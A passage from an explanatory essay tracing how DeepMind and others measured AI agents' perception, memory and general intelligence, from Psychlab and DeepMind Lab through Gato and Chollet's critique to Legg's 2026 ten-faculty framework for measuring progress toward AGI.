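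Recent models that can reason before answering behave differently. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that such models generated while looking for a red T. When colour alone identified the T, GPT-5.5 used about the same number of tokens however many letters were shown. When it had to combine colour and shape, it used about five more tokens for each extra letter.

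The resemblance to people is only partial. People's search times rise more steeply when the target is absent, because they check more of the display before giving up, while GPT-5.5's effort rose more steeply when the target was present. A model can also succeed without rising effort. Claude Opus 4.8 generated only about five tokens per trial and was still right 98% of the time on the largest conjunction displays.

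When a model answers without reasoning, the effect of a crowded display can appear in its errors instead. In Burden, Prunty and colleagues' *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025), GPT-4o located a digit with a unique colour about 85% of the time regardless of how many other digits there were, but it became less accurate in crowded displays when it had to find the digit by shape.

In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave the same displays to three small Google models and 1,250 people, a far better human sample than Psychlab's. Across 18 conditions, the error rates of models and people had a rank correlation of 0.82, but the two groups evidently searched in different ways. People took extra time to confirm that a target was absent, while the models often defaulted to one answer in the hardest displays. In one condition, the models missed many targets but were almost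 perfect when no target was present.

*CogArena* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI agents through interactive behavioural experiments, scores accuracy separately from resemblance to human behaviour. Separate scores are useful for agents like UNREAL, which was almost perfectly accurate at visual search but did not show the human pattern of response times.

### Legg's part in Psychlab

Legg is 11th of the paper's 13 authors. The paper does not list individual contributions. It also does not cite his 2007 definition of intelligence or the formula based on it, so any influence of the definition on Psychlab is an inference.

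Psychlab and the 2007 formula both convey tasks through rewards, but animal trainers had long done the same, so this is poor evidence of Legg's influence. The two also differ in that the formula produces one number, whereas Psychlab measures abilities separately and reveals differences that a single number would hide. UNREAL's average on the 13 levels did not indicate that it would find a coloured bar almost every time but fail to notice when one had changed.

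### Memory tasks with held-out tests

DeepMind researchers soon used Psychlab tasks to develop agents with better memories. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (Wayne, Hung and colleagues, 2018) presented MERLIN, an agent that learns to compress its observations by predicting them and stores the results in an external memory. MERLIN made almost no errors on the arbitrary visuomotor mapping task and outperformed a human tester. It also coped immediately with a new set of artificial images.

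Their explanation may also account for some of UNREAL's failures. An ordinary agent learns what to remember by tracing a reward back to earlier events, but usually only over a short stretch of time. With a window of 20 steps, or about 1.3 seconds, a reward for a correct answer cannot directly train the agent to store something it saw five seconds earlier. Jaderberg and colleagues had also trained UNREAL with 20-step windows. MERLIN used the same window, but learning to predict trained it to store information before any reward arrived.

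*Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) built on this work with a set of 13 memory tasks. Four ran in Psychlab: visuomotor mapping, continuous recognition, change detection and a new task called What Then Where. In the new task, the agent sees a digit, sees it again among three others, and then has to look to where it was in that group.

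The set also addressed a weakness of DMLab-30, where most levels have no separate test version. Agents trained on a small and a large version of each task. Faulkner and colleagues tested them on a medium and an extra-large version, both with unfamiliar images, colours or other details. In change detection, for example, agents trained with delays of 2 to 8 or 64 to 128 seconds. The test delays were 16 or 32 seconds in the medium version and 130 to 250 seconds in the extra-large one.

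The Memory Recall Agent builds on IMPALA, which has an LSTM. It adds an external memory and a training task that involves predicting future observations. The table gives scores on the Psychlab tasks as a percentage of the human score on the same version of the task.

| Task | LSTM only, training | Full agent, training | Full agent, medium test | Full agent, extra-large test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
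| Visuomotor mapping | 67% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Continuous recognition | 55% | 101% | 101% | 98% |
| Change detection | 55% | 103% | 87% | 92% |
| What Then Where | 74% | 48% | 46% | 31% |

Continuous recognition and change detection each have only two possible answers, so an agent that guesses gets about half the human score. The LSTM-only agent's 55% is therefore close to guessing, much like UNREAL's failure the year before.

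Adding the prediction task to the LSTM, without the external memory, raised its change detection score in training from 55% to 102% of the human score. The LSTM could evidently hold the necessary information once it had learned what to keep. This supports Leibo and colleagues' view that UNREAL's problem was learning to use its memory.

Hafner and colleagues later got a similar improvement with Dreamer, which also learns by prediction. On DMLab-30's version of change detection, Dreamer scored 44.3 after 100 million steps, while IMPALA scored 29.6 after ten billion.

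Across all 13 tasks, the Memory Recall Agent averaged 92.9% of the human score in training but only 56.2% on the medium tests and 52.6% on the extra-large ones. The drop was small for visuomotor mapping and continuous recognition, which an agent can solve by matching single images, and tended to be larger on harder tasks. The training average somewhat overstates how close the agent came to human performance because, unlike the DMLab-30 average, it isn't capped at the human level, and the agent was superhuman on a maze and a reasoning task. Most of the human scores came from only five runs per level.

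### Children in DeepMind Lab

In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) used DeepMind Lab's mazes to study how people explore. They built a simple controller that gave young children the same four movements an agent would have. The children first explored a maze freely and then searched the same maze for a gummy sweet.

In the preliminary results, the least exploratory children saw about 22% of the maze during free play and later took 95 steps on average to find the sweet. The most exploratory saw up to 71% and took 66 steps. Kosoy and colleagues also compared the children's choices at junctions with depth-first search, a method that follows one path to its end before returning to the last untried branch. The choices matched it 90% of the time in free play and 96% during the search for the sweet.

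Kosoy and colleagues inferred that the children had built a mental map of the maze. But some children may have been better with the controller, which would have helped them both explore and reach the sweet. A third round, with the most direct route blocked, tested the inference further, since a child with a good map should find a detour sooner. The early data showed no link between free exploration and the number of steps children took in that round.

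In a second experiment, some of the children had a trail of apples leading to the goal. These children seemed to explore less, but they did no worse when the main route was later blocked. Kosoy and colleagues expected most deep RL agents to explore less systematically than the children, but had not yet run any in these mazes.

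## From virtual worlds to a profile of human faculties, 2019 to 2026

By 2020 DeepMind was building many of its environments in another game engine, Unity. In *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence*, Carter, Sanchez and colleagues (2020) described the company's goal as agents that can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", repeating Legg's 2007 wording without naming him. They considered DeepMind Lab excellent for learning to navigate but poor for learning how objects move and interact. Unity had more realistic physics, lighting and shadows.

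DeepMind Lab later stopped being maintained. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) compares 11 virtual worlds. A revised version, which cites research from 2024, lists DeepMind Lab as free and customisable but not actively maintained. Voudouris and colleagues add that few researchers know Lua, the language of its level scripts, as well as Python. Their own platform runs on Unity and includes 900 tasks based on animal experiments. In one kind of task, a reward drops out of sight behind a wall and the agent has to work out where it is.

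Some researchers still use DeepMind Lab or material from it. *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) ran a navigation agent there on a fixed map, then moved the goal to another corner to see how the agent adapted. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) reused only the layouts of three fixed mazes, rebuilding them in a simple grid world where the agent sees six squares at a time. *Composition of Memory Experts for Diffusion World Models* (Stapf, Acuaviva Huertos and colleagues, 2026) used videos of DeepMind Lab mazes to study models that predict future video frames. Without a long memory, such a model may show different contents when the camera returns to a room.

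### Gato and the 255 levels

In 2022 DeepMind used DeepMind Lab levels to help train Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato as a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The researchers converted text, images and button presses into one sequence of tokens, and Gato learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action. It therefore learned by imitation, whereas UNREAL and IMPALA had learned from rewards.

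Gato's training examples for DeepMind Lab came from an IMPALA agent. Reed and colleagues trained this agent on 18 levels that generate a new map for each episode, then recorded its play on those levels and on 237 handcrafted ones. Each handcrafted level keeps almost the same map between episodes and varies mainly in details such as wall colour and lighting. Gato trained on 16.4 million recorded episodes from 254 of these 255 levels. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 control tasks. The expert was usually another program, so these scores do not measure Gato against people.

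The researchers held one level out of training, in which the agent has to collect green apples before a gold one. They had hoped Gato could learn a new task from demonstrations in its prompt, but the demonstrations were too long for its memory. Instead, they gave a smaller version further training on up to 1,000 recorded episodes of the new task. A model previously trained only on DeepMind Lab came close to the maximum reward of 19, and adding data from all the other environments brought no visible benefit.

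This is good evidence that training on many levels helps with another level of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence of general ability, because the apple level had familiar controls and graphics and the model received examples of the correct behaviour. When the held-out task was the Atari game Boxing, earlier training did not help, and a model that started from scratch seemed to do better.

### Can training buy a high score?

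Three years earlier, François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had explained in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) why results like these are hard to interpret. He argued that developers can raise a system's skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, so a high score may be weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new.

His example is a lookup table that stores a good action for every situation it has seen. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, the table could master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited data. But it would generalise no better than it did at the start, because it would still only look up the nearest match.

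Chollet also points to OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of simulated play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

Using many tasks does not remove the problem if developers know the tasks in advance. In Chollet's view, randomly generating levels does not remove it either, because developers can use the generator to produce as much practice material as they like. The objection therefore applies to DMLab-30 and even to DeepMind Lab's `random_maze`, where every test map is new but comes from a generator developers can already use.

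Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are. On this view, a score on a familiar level means little unless the amount of training is also reported. Hafner and colleagues' comparison of Dreamer with IMPALA on change detection reports both, which makes it more informative than most.

The 2007 formula only partly avoids the objection. It penalises an agent for learning slowly within an environment, but not an agent that starts with the right knowledge. The infinite range of environments limits this advantage, since no developer can prepare an agent for all of them separately. Any practical test has a finite list of environments, so such preparation becomes possible again.

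Training on many things can also reduce the training needed to learn a new skill later. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) withheld a skill from models trained on chess, web text or a written notation for molecules, then measured how much data they needed to acquire it. Models that had reached a certain level of general performance needed 24% to 38% as much training as models starting from scratch, and further general progress reduced the amount again. Some prior training therefore improves the ability Chollet wants to measure, at least for skills related to that training. A test of final skill alone cannot separate this benefit from the effect of practice on the test task.

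Greg Kamradt, president of ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, has applied the same reasoning to a language model playing Pokémon. Although its training data included a great deal of Pokémon material, the model got stuck in one place for three days.

### Did general intelligence need a 3D world?

Beattie and colleagues suggested in 2016 that much of general intelligence might be unlikely to arise without a rich environment. The most general AI systems have since grown out of language models, which learned mainly from text and later began to handle images, use tools and take actions. This is strong evidence against the idea that an agent has to develop its intelligence by moving around a 3D world. A result from Gato adds a little more evidence, since training only on images and text helped it learn the apple level.

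A weaker version of the argument still holds. Language models learn from text written by people who live in a physical world, so they may learn about that world second-hand. Legg made this point in December 2025 in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. He expected AI systems to become more closely connected to reality as they learned from interaction, including in robots.

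Physical tasks also remain difficult for leading systems. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) gave seven frontier agents 35 experiments in a simulated laboratory, where they had to decide what to measure, operate the equipment and read the instruments through cameras. The best agent succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks. Handling the equipment was one obstacle. Agents could succeed when the operations were carried out for them, but knowing the method or the exact distances was not enough. Agents also misread instruments and stopped measuring too soon.

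3D worlds are still useful for practising and testing physical skills, but they now come after language in the order of development. This change doesn't show how much rich experience matters, because text from billions of human lives is also a very rich source of experience.

### Legg turns to human abilities

In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Legg explained how his view had changed. He still found it helpful to think of intelligence as performance across many domains, but called the choice of reference machine an unresolved part of the 2007 framework.

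Legg's solution was to use human intelligence as the reference point because it matters to people. He said that it exists and has transformed the world, and that a machine that matched it would be economically and philosophically important. One could imagine a reference machine that emphasised the kinds of environments people live in, he said, or simply build machines that match human abilities. This is the clearest documented link between the formula and his later proposals. His answer also resembles his 2011 remark with Veness about a reference machine with 3D space and elementary physics, although he did not mention DeepMind Lab in this part of the interview.

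By AGI he meant a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. Testing for it would require a broad suite of tasks with known human performance. He named two abilities that the language-model benchmarks of 2023 missed:

- **Understanding streaming video.** The benchmarks were designed for models that worked with text.
- **Episodic memory.** A person can hear something once and remember it the next day. Language models could use what was in their current input and learned slowly in training, but had nothing in between.

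In the 2025 interview, Legg described a test with two stages. First, the system attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which testers know how people typically perform. If it falls short on any of them, it is not AGI. If it passes, a team spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot, and may look inside the system to find one. If the team finds no such task, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes.

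The second stage partly addresses Chollet's concern, because developers cannot train for tasks that nobody has invented yet. But its result depends on the team's skill and patience, so two teams could reach different verdicts on the same system.

At the time Legg considered AI systems uneven. They could use far more languages than any person, but were weak at learning new skills over long periods and at some visual reasoning. They could misjudge which of two cars was bigger when one was further away, or miscount the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. He argued that a society preparing for AGI has to understand such differences, and that "you can't just put it on a single dimension", as the universal intelligence measure had done.

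Legg called this standard "minimal AGI" and saw a 50% chance that AI would meet it by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. "Full AGI" would cover everything human minds can do, including composing great symphonies and devising new theories in physics.

In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to a similar definition that Legg had posted online. He argued that requiring only better than typical human performance lowered the standard he and Legg had discussed publicly a year earlier. Legg chose the lower bar because a higher one would exclude many people, whom everyone regards as generally intelligent. Distinguishing minimal from full AGI makes the disagreement less serious, provided that nobody treats the first as proof of the second.

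### The ten faculties

In March 2026 Legg and 12 co-authors turned the idea of a broad human test into a more detailed plan. Their paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several others. The table also shows which of Psychlab's eight tasks touch each faculty. This matching is approximate and does not come from either paper.

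| Faculty | What it covers | Related Psychlab tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Acuity, Glass patterns, dot motion |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | None directly |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Visual search, object tracking |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Visuomotor mapping |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information | Continuous recognition, visuomotor mapping, change detection |
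| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | None |
| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | None |
| Executive functions | Planning, inhibition and flexibility | None directly |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular domains | None |
| Social cognition | Interpreting and responding to others | None |

Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, vary in format, and range from easy to very hard for people. Test items should stay private, so that a system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results.

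A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. This restriction makes sense for judging work that depends on schooling, but it leaves out many adults, so the sample's median score is not the median for humanity.

The result is a cognitive profile, showing the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. In a hypothetical example, one system beats 99% of people on nine faculties but only 20% on memory, while another beats 75% on all ten. The first system has the higher average, 91% against 75%, but only the second is above the human median on every faculty. The profile shows the first system's weakness in memory, which the average hides.

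Being above the median on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than "typical human performance" suggests. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be higher, but many ordinary people would still fall below the median on at least one faculty.

The paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests, and the day after the paper's date, Google DeepMind opened a competition to fill some of them. In the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) invited new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totalled $200,000. Submissions closed on 16 April, and the organisers planned to announce the results on 1 June.

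Burnell and colleagues call the framework a starting point and acknowledge several limits:

- Some human faculties may not matter for machines, and machines may have abilities that the list omits.
- A test may fail to isolate its faculty, and the same system can give different answers to the same question.
- Researchers still have to show how weakness in a faculty affects work in the real world. Cognitive tests cannot replace trials of a system in the job it will do.
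- Response speed matters but is not one of the ten. Nor are a system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks.
- Tools blur what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a question about history no longer tests its memory.

### Comparison with Psychlab

The two projects share people as well as an approach. Matthew Botvinick, Psychlab's senior author, also co-wrote the framework. Joel Leibo gave feedback on it, as did Zoubin Ghahramani and José Hernández-Orallo, the two who criticized virtual worlds in 2016. But Burnell and colleagues do not cite Psychlab, so its influence on the framework is an inference.

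Psychlab's tasks cover at most four faculties, or five if looking at a target counts as generating an action. They cover these narrowly, with no sound and almost no language. Psychlab's human results came from one expert observer, whereas the framework requires a sample large enough to show how people differ.

Language also removes one of Psychlab's main difficulties, which was that UNREAL had to work out each task from rewards. A modern system can read the same instructions as a person. It may misunderstand them, but testers can ask it to explain the task.

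Psychlab gives more detailed results than the framework's ten scores. UNREAL was almost perfect at visual search but performed at chance when tracking several objects, although both tasks count as attention. Averaging them into a single attention score would hide the failure. Legg's two-stage test would reveal it, because an agent that fails one task fails the test. Anyone using the framework would need to publish results for individual tasks alongside the ten scores.

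The framework also concerns what a system can do, regardless of how, whereas Psychlab was partly a study of how agents perform tasks. UNREAL's flat search times were among Psychlab's most interesting results, but in a cognitive profile they would matter only as a measure of speed.

### Comparison with the 2007 formula

Burnell and colleagues do not cite Legg and Hutter either. Legg's 2023 interview shows the connection in his own thinking, but not how much it influenced a paper with 13 authors.

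Unlike the formula, which produces one number without reference to people, the framework produces ten numbers that have meaning only in relation to people. It needs no reference machine, and anyone with enough money and volunteers could compute its results. But those results depend on which tasks represent each faculty, how testers combine the scores and whom they recruit. These choices are easier to inspect than a reference machine because critics can examine and dispute the tasks.

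Chollet, whose paper Burnell and colleagues cite, advises against using psychology's lists of human abilities as a strict template for AI, since psychologists still dispute these lists and they may be too centred on people. Burnell and colleagues largely accept this advice by calling their own list provisional.

Chollet's other warning is harder to heed. He would exclude abilities that come mainly from experience, such as reading and writing, and test the capacity to acquire new ones. The framework includes learning as a faculty, but it also counts reading comprehension and knowledge of law, medicine and history. Private test items prevent a system from memorising the answers, but its developers can still train it heavily on similar questions. A high memory score could therefore reflect how much knowledge the system gained from that training. That is a serious flaw if the aim is to measure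 how well a system learns, though it may be acceptable if the aim is to find out what it can do.

A human percentile, like DMLab-30's capped score, also has an upper limit, because it cannot separate two systems that both outperform everyone in the sample. The 2007 formula has no ceiling at the human level and could in principle rank them. Legg has not found a replacement for that part of the formula. He told Fry that every definition of superintelligence he had come up with had significant problems.
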